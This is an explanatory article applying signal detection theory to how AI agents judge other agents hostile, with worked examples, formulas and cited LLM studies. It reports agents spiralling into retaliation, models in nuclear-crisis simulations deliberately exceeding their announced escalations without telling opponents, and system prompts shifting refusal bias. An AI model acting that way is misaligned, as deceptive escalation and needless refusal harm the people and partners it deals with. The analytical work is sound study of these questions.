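# Sensitivity and response bias in AI agents' judgments that others are hostile

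## Two reasons an agent may see too much hostility

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions of its own. Many agents now exchange messages, share files, bargain and compete with other agents, and each has to judge what the others intend. A hostile reading is a judgment that another agent intends harm. An agent can make too many hostile readings because it is poor at telling hostile conduct from harmless conduct. It can also tell them apart well enough but still answer "hostile" on very weak evidence. Signal detection theory, a statistical framework for decisions under uncertainty, measures each fault separately.

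A small case shows the problem. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had pairs of agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up better off if both cooperate. All the agents ran on the same language model, Gemma-3-12B. In each of 30 rounds, chance flipped a player's intended move 10% of the time, so an agent that saw a defection could not know whether its partner had meant it. In one game without messages, an agent defected on purpose in round 6 to probe its partner. The two then retaliated out of step with each other, and by round 20 each had decided that the other was unlikely ever to cooperate again. They defected until the end. (By then the hostile reading was largely true, since each was in fact retaliating.)

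*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a version with higher stakes, in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Any nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of landing one to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder than the model had chosen. The model that had the accident was told about it, but its opponent saw only the escalation. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and Payne reports that the models took their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. He calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain others' actions by their character rather than their circumstances.

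He may be right, but the games don't establish it. Deliberate overshooting was common. Claude went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones, which Payne regards as a strategy. An opponent who assumed Claude overshot on purpose would probably have been correct most of the time. Testing whether the models saw too much hostility would require comparing how often they inferred intent after accidents and after deliberate escalations. Payne does not report that comparison.

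A count of hostile readings alone cannot show whether an agent is too suspicious or has met more hostile agents. Scoring the answers for accuracy may not show which way the agent is biased either. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a benchmark about when to call a software tool. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on should-call and should-not-call examples. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. They were about equally good at separating the two kinds of example, so gemma-2-9b needed to call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often, but the accuracies did not show this. Calibration scores, which compare a model's confidence with how often it is right, have a similar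 limitation. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that these scores could not distinguish between models with clearly different mixes of ability and bias.

### Four outcomes and two distributions

If the tester knows whether the other agent is hostile in each case, every answer falls into one of four classes. When the other agent is hostile, the answer "hostile" is a hit and "harmless" is a miss. When the other agent is harmless, "hostile" is a false alarm and "harmless" is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of hostile cases that the tested agent judges hostile. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless cases that it judges hostile. H and FA determine all four rates, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA.

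A test therefore needs both hostile and non-hostile cases. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and answers "yes, I saw this one" every time. The person would get a perfect score this way with an excellent memory or with none at all. Similarly, an agent that spots every attack in a set of only attacks may be calling everything an attack.

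The theory assumes that before answering, the judge has some amount of evidence for hostility in each case, which we can picture as a single number. The wording of a message, the sender's record and the timing all contribute to it. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes a person on a foggy street who combines a sound like footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline into one impression that somebody is there. The number varies even among cases of the same kind. Some harmless cases look hostile, such as a curt refusal or a file that disappears at the wrong moment, and some attacks look innocent. Plotted on a line, the harmless cases form one bell curve and the hostile cases form another further to the right, and the two overlap.

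Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d' is 0, the curves coincide and the judge cannot tell the cases apart. The criterion, c, is the point on the line above which the judge answers "hostile". It is measured from the neutral point halfway between the peaks, so a negative c means the judge needs less evidence to say "hostile", and a positive c means it needs more. The criterion measures response bias, which is a tendency to favour one answer whatever the evidence.

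Moving the criterion left raises both hits and false alarms, and moving it right lowers both. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that the only way to increase hits while reducing false alarms is to reduce the overlap between the curves.

We can't observe the curves directly, but we can calculate their positions from the two rates using the function z. The value z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(.84) is about 1, and z(.16) is about −1.

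Now put the hostile peak at +d'/2 and the harmless peak at −d'/2. The hit rate is the part of the hostile curve above the criterion, which gives z(H) = d'/2 − c. The false-alarm rate is the part of the harmless curve above the criterion, which gives z(FA) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves d', and adding them leaves −2c:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, so that a positive value means the agent is more ready to say "hostile". Anyone comparing studies has to check which version each one uses. The formulas also assume that the two curves are equally wide, which is often untrue.

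These formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens easily in short tests. The log-linear correction that Stanislaw and Todorov describe adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of hostile cases and to the number of non-hostile cases. An agent that catches 25 out of 25 hostile cases then gets a hit rate of 25.5/26, or .98, instead of 1. Advocates of the correction apply it to every data set, whether or not it contains extreme rates. Wixted warns that if many rates are at the extremes, the test itself is probably too easy or too short, and no correction will fix that.

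Two people can be equally sensitive and still differ in accuracy, because accuracy also depends on response bias. Wixted compares two people on a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has a hit rate of .84 and a false-alarm rate of .16, and is right 84% of the time. The other has rates of .98 and .50, and is right 74% of the time. Both have a d' of about 2.0, so they remember equally well. The ten-point difference comes from the second person's readiness to say "old", which corresponds to a criterion of about −1.

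### Three agents

Suppose three agents judge messages from senders whose intentions the tester knows. The table shows each agent's rates and the results those rates would produce if 10 of every 100 messages were hostile.

| | Reference | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | .80 | .90 | .70 |
| False-alarm rate, FA | .20 | .40 | .40 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.68 | 1.53 | 0.78 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.51 | −0.14 |
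| Hostile readings per 100 messages | 26 | 45 | 43 |
| Correct answers per 100 messages | 80 | 63 | 61 |
| False-alarm rate at a neutral criterion | 20% | 22% | 35% |

For Agent A, z(.90) is 1.28 and z(.40) is −0.25. Their difference, d', is 1.53. Their sum is 1.03, and c is half of that with the sign reversed, or −0.51.

Agents A and B each raise false alarms on 40% of harmless messages. They also have almost the same number of hostile readings (45 and 43) and almost the same score (63 and 61). (An agent that never answered "hostile" would score 90.) A developer who saw only these figures would assume that both agents had the same fault.

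Agent A separates hostile from harmless messages nearly as well as the reference agent, and its false alarms come mostly from its low criterion. At a neutral criterion, its false-alarm rate would fall to about 22%, but its hit rate would also drop, from 90% to 78%. The same change would barely help Agent B, whose false-alarm rate would still be about 35%.

Raising Agent B's criterion further, to about +0.45, would lower its false-alarm rate to the reference agent's 20%. But B would then catch only 47% of the hostile messages, compared with 76% for Agent A at the same false-alarm rate. No criterion works well for B because its two curves overlap too much.

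### When a low criterion is right

So far "neutral" has meant only the midpoint between the curves. That midpoint is the best place for the criterion if hostile and harmless cases are equally common and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Neither condition is likely to hold among real agents.

Landy derives the best criterion for the general case. Given some evidence, the judge should answer "hostile" when the expected cost of a miss (the probability that the case is hostile, times what a miss costs) is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm (the probability that it is harmless, times what a false alarm costs). By Bayes' rule, this happens when the evidence favours hostility by more than a certain factor, β:

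β = (odds of harmless to hostile cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

For two equally wide bell curves, evidence at a distance x from the midpoint favours hostility by a factor of e raised to the power d'x. Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the optimal criterion:

c = ln(β)/d'

(Landy counts from the peak of the harmless curve instead of the midpoint, so his version has an extra d'/2.)

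Suppose Agent A works with a base rate (the share of cases that are truly hostile) of 10%, so the odds of harmless to hostile are 9 to 1. Suppose also that a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it might if a miss let an intruder into a payment system and a false alarm only held up a message for review. Then β is 9 × 1/20, or 0.45, its logarithm is −0.80, and the optimal criterion is −0.52. Agent A's criterion of −0.51 is almost exactly right for those stakes, even though the agent calls 40% of harmless messages hostile.

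Adding up the harm from both kinds of error confirms this. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed attack does 20, Agent A's one miss and 36 false alarms per 100 messages do 56 units of harm. At a neutral criterion it would miss 2.2 attacks on average and raise 20 false alarms, for about 64 units, so removing the bias would make the agent worse.

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, β is 9 and the optimum moves to +1.43. Agent A would call only about 1% of harmless messages hostile and catch about a quarter of the attacks. Its errors would fall from 37 per 100 messages to about 9, only slightly fewer than the 10 it would make by never answering "hostile". An agent with A's sensitivity should therefore raise very few alarms when attacks are rare and missing one is no worse than a false alarm.

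If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, Agent B's optimum is −1.03. This is further from zero than A's because a judge with weaker evidence should give more weight to the stakes. Agent B's actual value is −0.14, so by this standard it is too reluctant to say "hostile", despite its many false alarms.

Base rates and the consequences of errors often favor different criteria. In Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, bombs are very rare, which favors a high criterion, but missing one is catastrophic, which favors a low one. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Signal detection theory* contrasts a doctor, who may reasonably diagnose a dangerous disease on incomplete data, with an officer who must decide whether a nuclear attack has begun and for whom a false alarm is unthinkable. Payne's models were closer to the officer's position, though they also risked losing if they held back, and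 it isn't obvious what criterion they should have used.

The base rate matters just as much in the noisy prisoner's dilemma. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) describe the observer's choice as "deliberate hostility, or unintended error?" If chance flips 10% of moves, a single defection is more likely a slip than a choice only if the observer was already more than 90% sure the partner meant to cooperate. Mahadew and Shock show that once noise has lowered that confidence far enough, an agent that is still good at telling slips from hostility can retaliate simply because hostility has become the more likely explanation.

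A low criterion is therefore not an error in itself. A critic who calls it one has to state the base rate of hostility and how serious the consequences of each kind of mistake are. Payoff experiments provide a further test by changing those consequences and measuring whether the agent's criterion moves.

### Origins, and why the repairs differ

The idea that noisy evidence causes errors of judgment goes back to Gustav Fechner, who used it in 1860 to explain why people sometimes mistake the lighter of two weights for the heavier. Signal detection theory itself dates from the early 1950s, when mathematicians and engineers at the University of Michigan, Harvard and MIT were studying how to detect signals in noisy communication channels. Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to human vision in 1954. David Green and Swets set out the whole theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*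 (1966), which is still the standard reference.

In 1949, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This disturbed the profession until it emerged that some of the disagreement came from radiologists using different criteria. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low criterion and re-examine the positives with a high one.

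That remedy changes the criterion, so it would have done little to help a radiologist who could not see the tumour. Stanislaw and Todorov give a similar warning about factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, and the remedies that managers adopted for it would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined instead.

The same split appears in language models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models fixed sets of safe and unsafe requests and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. The response they studied was refusal, so a hit was refusing an unsafe request and a lower criterion meant readier to refuse. Prompts that stressed refusing gave an average criterion of 0.30, against 0.55 for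 prompts that stressed answering, and the difference ran in that direction in all 13 models. The effects on sensitivity were smaller and varied from model to model. Spelling the instructions out more clearly made models refuse more, without reliably making them better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. (The three proprietary models saw only about 30 requests each, so the evidence for them is thin.)

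If judgments of hostility respond to prompting as refusals do, adding a line such as "do not assume bad intent" to the system prompt would probably change Agent A's judgments in the way its developer wants. It would help Agent B much less, because Agent B needs better evidence, such as more of the other agent's history, or training on cases with known answers.

Dong and colleagues tested ways to repair both the criterion and sensitivity in models deciding whether to act. They moved the criterion by steering (adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations while it runs) and by training a model to imitate a steered copy of itself. The imitation training did not significantly change sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity but also moved the criterion, so developers who use this method need to measure the criterion again afterwards. Pushing models toward acting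 made them more accurate if they had been too reluctant to act and less accurate if they had been too ready.

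## What the mathematics can and cannot separate

A developer who measures d' and c again after each repair needs to know what could have changed them. The formulas assume that both evidence curves are bell curves of the same width, that the agent used one criterion throughout the test, and that the tester knew which cases were hostile. If one of these assumptions is false, a change in criterion can look like a change in sensitivity, and inconsistency can look like poor judgment. Even if they all hold, a negative c has several possible causes that produce the same hit and false-alarm rates.

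### Curves of unequal width

The exact shape of the curves seems to matter little. In *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, Kornbrot (2005) fitted bell curves and the slightly different curves of a rival theory to four people's judgments of line length. The two theories fitted about equally well when the curves' widths were allowed to differ.

Width matters more. Hostile conduct probably varies more than harmless conduct, because it runs from open threats to carefully disguised sabotage, and its curve would then be the wider one. (Language models have shown unequal widths in some tests, as a later section describes.)

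To see the widths, the tester needs the agent's hit and false-alarm rates at several criteria. The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the agent never answers "hostile", to the top right, where it always does. The more sensitive the agent, the further the curve bulges towards the top left. Applying the function z to both rates turns the curve into a straight line:

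z(H) = s × z(FA) + a constant

The slope, s, is the standard deviation of the harmless curve divided by that of the hostile curve. If the curves are equally wide, s is 1, the constant is d', and z(H) − z(FA) is the same at every criterion. If the hostile curve is wider, s is less than 1 and the difference changes with the criterion.

The table shows results at two criteria for a hypothetical agent. Its harmless curve has a standard deviation of 1, and its hostile curve is centered 1.5 higher and is 1.25 times as wide, so s is 0.8.

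| | Low criterion | High criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | .88 | .50 |
| False-alarm rate, FA | .50 | .07 |
| d' | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| c | −0.60 | +0.75 |
| d_a | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The agent has the same evidence in both columns. If adding "do not assume bad intent" to the prompt moved it from the left column to the right, its d' would rise by a quarter, and a developer might conclude that the agent had become better at recognising hostility.

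The last row avoids this error. The measure d_a divides the distance between the peaks by an average of the two widths (the root mean square of the standard deviations), and it equals d' when the widths are the same:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

To calculate d_a, we need to know the slope, s. One pair of rates can't determine it, because the pair gives only one point and a line of any slope can pass through a point. The pair in the right-hand column gives a d_a of 1.33 if s is 0.8, 1.50 if s is 1 and 1.66 if s is 1.25. Running more trials at the same criterion would locate the point more precisely, but we still couldn't calculate the slope.

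A tester can get more pairs of hit and false-alarm rates by changing the instructions or by asking for confidence ratings. With a six-point scale from "certainly harmless" to "certainly hostile", the tester first counts only the top rating as "hostile", then the top two, and so on, which gives five pairs. Ratings take less effort to collect but are less reliable. Kornbrot notes that sensitivity estimates from ratings usually vary somewhat with the level of confidence, whereas estimates from separate conditions stay much the same when the bias changes.

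If the tester only wants to measure sensitivity, Wixted suggests a forced-choice test, in which the agent sees one hostile and one harmless message and must say which is hostile. The agent picks the message with more evidence of hostility, so it needs no criterion, and the percentage correct is a fair score. With equal widths, Agent A from the previous section would be right about 86% of the time and Agent B about 71%. The test doesn't measure how ready either agent is to call a single message hostile.

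### Scores with a hidden theory

Wixted argues that researchers who try to avoid these assumptions by using a simpler score cannot succeed, because every score calculated from one pair of rates implies a theory of the evidence. We can identify that theory by finding which pairs get the same score. All pairs with the same value of H − FA lie on a straight line, and so do all pairs with the same ratio of H to FA. Measured ROC curves are usually bent, so an agent that changes only its criterion moves from one straight line to another, and its score changes.

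The ratio of hits to false alarms changes with the criterion even when sensitivity stays the same. With d' fixed at 1.53, Agent A's ratio is 2.25 at its own criterion, 3.5 at a neutral one and about 18 at a criterion of +1.43. Balanced accuracy also changes with the criterion, because it equals (1 + H − FA)/2.

This mistake has affected police work. An analysis of 72 tests, with more than 13,000 witnesses, compared two kinds of photo lineup. The ratio of correct to false identifications was 7.72 when witnesses saw the photos one at a time and 5.78 when they saw them all together. Psychologists took the higher ratio to mean better accuracy, and about a third of US police precincts adopted the one-at-a-time method. Researchers later plotted ROC curves from experiments with some 5,400 people. None of the experiments found the one-at-a-time method more accurate, and all found some evidence that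 it was less accurate. The method had produced a higher ratio because witnesses who saw one photo at a time were less willing to pick anyone.

The original result was easy to replicate, which made people more confident in the wrong interpretation. Larger samples would not have helped either, because they make a difference in bias more likely to appear as a "significant" difference in accuracy. A benchmark that scores agents on millions of messages could go wrong in the same way.

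### Misreading the evidence, or demanding too little of it

Suppose all the assumptions hold and an agent's c is −0.51. This could mean that the agent needs little evidence before answering "hostile", or that it needs a normal amount but overestimates how much there is.

Let x be the evidence in a case, and let the agent answer "hostile" when x is above a criterion L. If the agent adds a constant k to the evidence in every case, it answers "hostile" when x + k > L. This is equivalent to x > L − k, the rule of an agent that reads the evidence correctly but has lowered its criterion by k. The two agents give the same answer in every case, so no analysis of those answers can tell them apart. The value of c is also the same for both, because c is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the curves, and moving the curves right by k changes that distance exactly as much as moving the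 criterion left by k.

Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, showed this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails than with inward-pointing ones. They simulated ten observers who classified lines of 5 and 7 cm as short or long. The tails changed the perceived length by 13%, and the observers always answered "long" when the perceived length exceeded 6 cm. The illusion changed c but not d', even though the decision rule stayed the same. When they removed the illusion and moved the decision rule instead, both measures had values similar to those in the first simulation.

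A change in c can come from perception, though many researchers had assumed it must come from the decision. For example, two objects that move through each other often seem to bounce if a sound plays as they meet. Grove and colleagues reported in 2012 that the sound changed c but not d', and concluded that it affected people's decisions. Witt and colleagues point out that a true illusion would have produced the same numbers. They also criticise tutorials, including Stanislaw and Todorov's, for describing c as a bias towards "responding yes", which readers can easily take to mean a deliberate strategy.

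The exception is a task of detecting a faint light that is present on some trials and absent on the others. An illusion about the light can affect only the curve for trials with the light. This changes d' but not the false-alarm rate, so any change in false alarms must come from the decision. Witt and colleagues conclude that c reflects the decision alone in such a task, but this holds only if the criterion is measured from the peak of the no-light curve, because the midpoint between the curves moves with the illusion. Tests of hostility rarely fit this exception, because even a harmless message has a tone, a sender and a time of arrival, and an agent can misread any of them.

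An agent might also overestimate the evidence of hostility only in harmless cases, perhaps because it mistakes curtness for aggression and its busiest colleagues are curt. Adding k to the harmless curve alone lowers d' by k and c by half of k. With a k of 0.9, the reference agent from the previous section (d' of 1.68, c of 0) would have a d' of 0.78, the same as Agent B's, and a c of −0.45. A developer might then conclude that the agent could not recognise hostility, although one misleading cue caused the drop in d'.

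### Measurements that could break the tie

Later researchers have largely accepted this argument and looked for extra measurements. Grading the evidence more finely is not enough. The psychometric function is the curve relating the share of "hostile" answers to the strength of the evidence. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* (2025) explains that a sideways shift of this curve can also come from either source.

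Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, added a matching task. Their 138 participants saw a line and then either classified it as shorter or longer than a reference line or adjusted a new line to match its length. They learned which task to do only after the line had disappeared. One group saw lines with Müller-Lyer arrowheads, another faced unequal penalties for the two kinds of error, and a third saw one kind of line more often than the other. All three manipulations shifted the criterion, with effect sizes of 0.67 for the illusion, 0.79 for the base rate and 1.08 for the penalties. Only the illusion changed the matched lengths, with an effect size of 1.29, compared with 0.15 for the base rate and −0.12 for the penalties.

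A similar test for an agent might ask it to choose, from a set of reference messages, the one about as threatening as the message being tested. But this would work only for some kinds of misreading. The illusion showed up in the matching because the arrowheads flanked the test line and not the line that people adjusted. If an agent reads the same amount of extra hostility into every message, including the reference messages, its matches will look perfect. Matching can detect a shift confined to certain cues, such as an exaggerated reaction to curt messages when the reference messages are polite.

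Such shifts also show up in the verdicts. If false alarms rise only among curt messages, a general lowering of the criterion can't explain the rise. The agent could still be holding curt messages to a separate, lower criterion, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Another option is to ask the agent for a probability as well as a verdict. A message at the midpoint between Agent A's two curves is equally likely to be hostile or harmless if both kinds are equally common. An agent that reads the evidence correctly but has a low criterion would put the probability of hostility at 50% and still answer "hostile". An agent that overestimates the evidence by 0.51 would put it at 69%.

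Experiments with people suggest some caution about this method. *The implied motion aftereffect changes decisions, but not confidence* (2021) describes, as its title indicates, a bias that changed decisions but not confidence, which is the pattern the method relies on. But *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2025) found that unequal base rates and unequal penalties both affected confidence. The effect of base rates is legitimate, because the more common answer is more likely to be right, but the penalties should have had no effect, because they carried no information about which answer was correct.

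Asking one question can also change the answers to another. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026), in *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, showed 505 people faint patterns and asked them to reproduce the contrast. When the experimenters mixed in trials that asked whether a pattern was present, penalties and base rates influenced the reproductions as well. Without those trials, the influence disappeared. Participants in the mixed version apparently decided first whether a pattern was present, and set the contrast to zero if they decided it was not. If language models behave similarly, testers should ask for the probability and the verdict in separate conversations.

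A preference for one answer word is easier to isolate. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, used two sets of instructions that linked perceptions to answers differently. A tester could likewise ask "Is this hostile?" in half the cases and "Is this harmless?" in the rest. A preference for "yes" would then produce more judgments of hostility under the first wording and fewer under the second. An agent that overestimates the evidence for hostility, or has a low criterion for it, would lean towards hostility under both wordings, so this method does not separate those two causes.

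The most direct approach would be to measure the evidence inside the agent. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* (2018) makes the general point that signal detection theory locates the criterion only relative to the internal evidence, so separating the two requires measuring the internal state. With language models, researchers can attempt this by reading the activations, which a later section discusses.

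### Expecting hostility and fearing a miss

Even if we knew that an agent read each message correctly and had a low criterion, we would not know why the criterion was low. Lynn and Barrett (2014) discuss a person deciding whether a scowling face is a threat. If missing a real threat would have bad consequences, it makes sense to treat even a mild scowl as anger. If a false alarm would have bad consequences, such as an embarrassing and needless apology, or if threats are rare, the person should require a stronger scowl. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) note in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that a scowling person may be concentrating hard.

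Verdicts cannot separate these reasons because the base-rate odds and the relative severity of the two errors affect the best criterion only through their product, β. For Agent A, c × d' is −0.78, which is ln(β), so β is about 0.46. This value would suit an agent that believed 10% of senders were hostile and considered a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. It would equally suit one that believed 50% were hostile and considered a miss about twice as bad, one that believed 69% were hostile and considered both errors equally bad, or one that believed 90% were hostile and considered a false alarm four times as bad as a miss.

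The right remedy for the bias depends on its cause. Accurate statistics about how often other agents attack should help an agent whose assumed base rate is too high, but would not help one that already has the right base rate and exaggerates the harm of missing an attack.

All this assumes that the agent sets its criterion sensibly given its beliefs and values, and it may not. According to Kornbrot, people generally move their criteria in the right direction but not far enough. An agent's β therefore describes its behaviour and is only weak evidence about its beliefs.

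Agents' c values can also differ because their sensitivity differs. The best amount of bias grows as sensitivity falls, as Lynn and Barrett emphasise and Agents A and B illustrated. If training reduces an agent's d', its c might become more negative even though the agent expects no more hostility than before and gives no more weight to misses. Comparing c × d' before and after training would account for this.

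Combining verdicts with the extra measurements gives a better chance of finding the cause. The table shows how each change should affect an agent that handles probabilities and consequences consistently.

| Change in the agent | Verdicts | Stated probability of hostility | Matching to reference messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates certain cues | More hostile | Higher | More hostile |
| Assumes a higher base rate | More hostile | Higher | Unchanged |
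| Considers misses more costly | More hostile | Unchanged | Unchanged |

An agent that exaggerates the evidence of hostility equally in every case would look the same on all three measures as one that assumes a higher base rate. By Bayes' rule, a higher base rate adds a constant to the log odds of hostility in every case, and so does a uniform exaggeration. To separate them, the tester could state the true base rate and see whether this corrects the agent's probabilities. The results on human confidence give reason to doubt that real agents will follow the table exactly.

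### Inconsistency that looks like poor discrimination

An agent's criterion may also change during the test. Suppose an agent has a d' of 1.5 throughout. Half the questions are worded "Could this be an attack?", and its c on those is −0.8. The other half are worded "Is this definitely an attack?", and its c on those is +0.8.

| | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could this be an attack?" | .94 | .52 | 1.50 | −0.80 |
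| "Is this definitely an attack?" | .48 | .06 | 1.50 | +0.80 |
| All answers pooled | .71 | .29 | 1.11 | 0 |

The agent is strongly biased under both wordings, but in opposite directions, so pooling the data makes it appear unbiased. Pooling also lowers its measured sensitivity by a quarter, to a mediocre level. The remedy is to calculate d' and c for each wording before averaging, which requires enough hostile and harmless cases under each.

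Pooling distorts d' more if the wordings are unevenly distributed between hostile and harmless cases. If every hostile case came with the first question and every harmless case with the second, the hit rate would be .94, the false-alarm rate .06 and d' 3.10. With the pairing reversed, d' would be −0.10. Witt and colleagues warn about this kind of pairing in experiments on perception, where it can produce a difference in d' from bias alone.

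A criterion that varies from case to case under a single wording is harder to deal with. The agent's answer depends on the difference between the evidence and the criterion, and the variance of that difference is the sum of their two variances. As Kornbrot explains, a simple two-choice test cannot separate the two. If the criterion in this example varied along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, the measured d' would be 1.5/√(1 + 0.8²), or about 1.17. Such inconsistency can also hide real shifts in the criterion, according to *Decision noise* (2008). Repeating identical cases gives some idea of the inconsistency, because disagreement among the answers can't come from differences between the messages.

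### Cases with no fact about intent

Hits and false alarms exist only if each case has a true answer. Many tests of suspicion use ambiguous stories that have none. For example, a colleague overwrites the agent's file, and whoever wrote the story never decided whether the colleague meant to. If the agent calls 60% of such stories hostile, the tester can't calculate d' or c from that percentage. Comparing percentages can show that one agent is readier to infer hostility than another, or that a new prompt has made the same agent readier. But it can't show that either agent is too ready, because an agent that detects real hostility very well and one that can't detect it at all could both call 60% of the stories hostile.

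When human opinions serve as the true answers, d' measures how well the agent separates cases that people call hostile from those they call harmless, and c measures its bias relative to those people's own criterion. If those people were too suspicious, an accurate agent would look too trusting. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues make a similar point about visual illusions, where the meaning of a criterion shift depends on what the experimenter counts as correct.

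Simulations can provide more reliable labels. A tester can secretly instruct some senders to do harm, or record which moves in a game were flipped at random, as in the noisy prisoner's dilemma. Some labels may still be wrong, for example if a sender told to sabotage a project sends an ordinary message first. If a tenth of the hostile labels and a tenth of the harmless labels were wrong, the reference agent's hit rate would fall from .80 to .74 and its false-alarm rate would rise from .20 to .26. Its measured d' would drop from 1.68 to 1.29, even though its judgments were the same.

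## Tests that grade the evidence of hostility

A simulation can record how strongly each partner's conduct suggested hostility, as well as whether the partner was hostile. This gives the tester a scale that stays the same from one agent to the next, which labels alone don't provide. If a tester replaces polite harmless messages with curt harmless ones, an agent's false-alarm rate will probably rise and its criterion c will fall, although the agent has not changed. Dong and colleagues object to existing benchmarks for this reason. Each has its own mix of examples, so a criterion of zero on one may not match a criterion of zero on another.

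An evidence score solves this problem. The test's designer gives every case a number, positive if the case points to hostility and negative if it points to innocence, and then compares agents at the same number. (*LLMs as Signal Detectors* instead takes each model's own confidence in its answer as the evidence, so its criteria sit on a different scale for each model.)

### A noisy game with scripted partners

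Suppose a tester scripts a partner to be either harmless or hostile, and an agent watches it play five rounds of a game in which players cooperate or defect. A harmless partner always means to cooperate, but accidents turn 10% of its moves into defections. A hostile partner defects in 60% of rounds and cooperates in the rest to hide its aim. The tester tells the agent both figures and asks whether this partner is hostile.

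The natural evidence score here is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times likelier the partner's moves are if it is hostile than if it is harmless. A defection is six times as likely from a hostile partner, so it adds ln(6), or 1.79. A round of cooperation is less than half as likely (0.4 against 0.9), so it subtracts 0.81. With k defections in five rounds, the score is:

x = 1.79k − 0.81(5 − k)

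The tester runs many such games and fits a psychometric function to the agent's answers:

P("hostile") = σ(a(x − τ))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. The crossing point τ is the score at which the agent answers "hostile" half the time. It reflects the criterion, and a negative τ means the agent needs less evidence. The slope a reflects sensitivity. At the crossing point, the probability of answering "hostile" rises by a/4 per unit of evidence, which is 30 percentage points for an agent with a = 1.2 and 7.5 points for one with a = 0.3.

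The table compares two hypothetical agents. Agent M has an a of 1.2 and a τ of −1.5. Agent N has an a of 0.3 and a τ of 0.

| Defections in five rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence score, x | −4.05 | −1.45 | +1.15 | +3.75 |
| Share of harmless partners | 59% | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| Share of hostile partners | 1% | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| Probability of hostility if half of partners are hostile | 2% | 19% | 76% | 98% |
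| Agent M answers "hostile" | 4% | 51% | 96% | over 99% |
| Agent N answers "hostile" | 23% | 39% | 59% | 76% |

(The remaining third of hostile partners defect four or five times.)

After one defection the probability of hostility is 19%, but Agent M answers "hostile" 51% of the time and Agent N 39%. A tester who used only this case would conclude that both agents were too suspicious and that M was worse. The rest of the table shows that the two agents have different faults. Agent M almost never accuses a partner with a clean record and almost always accuses one that has defected twice, so it uses the evidence well but accuses too early. Agent N accuses 23% of partners that have never defected and clears 24% of those that have defected three times.

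Over all games, M raises false alarms on 27% of harmless partners and N on 31%. As with Agents A and B, a higher criterion would reduce false alarms without missing many more hostile partners only for the more sensitive agent, here M. With criteria high enough to lower both false-alarm rates to 12%, M would still catch 87% of hostile partners, but N would catch only 47%.

Whether M reacts too early depends on the stakes. On a log-likelihood scale, the best cutoff is ln(β). It is 0 when base rates are equal and both errors are equally bad, and −0.80 at Agent A's stakes (10% of partners hostile, a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm). In both cases, the agent should accuse after two defections but not after one. If 10% of partners are hostile and the errors are equally bad, the cutoff is +2.20 and the agent should wait for a third defection.

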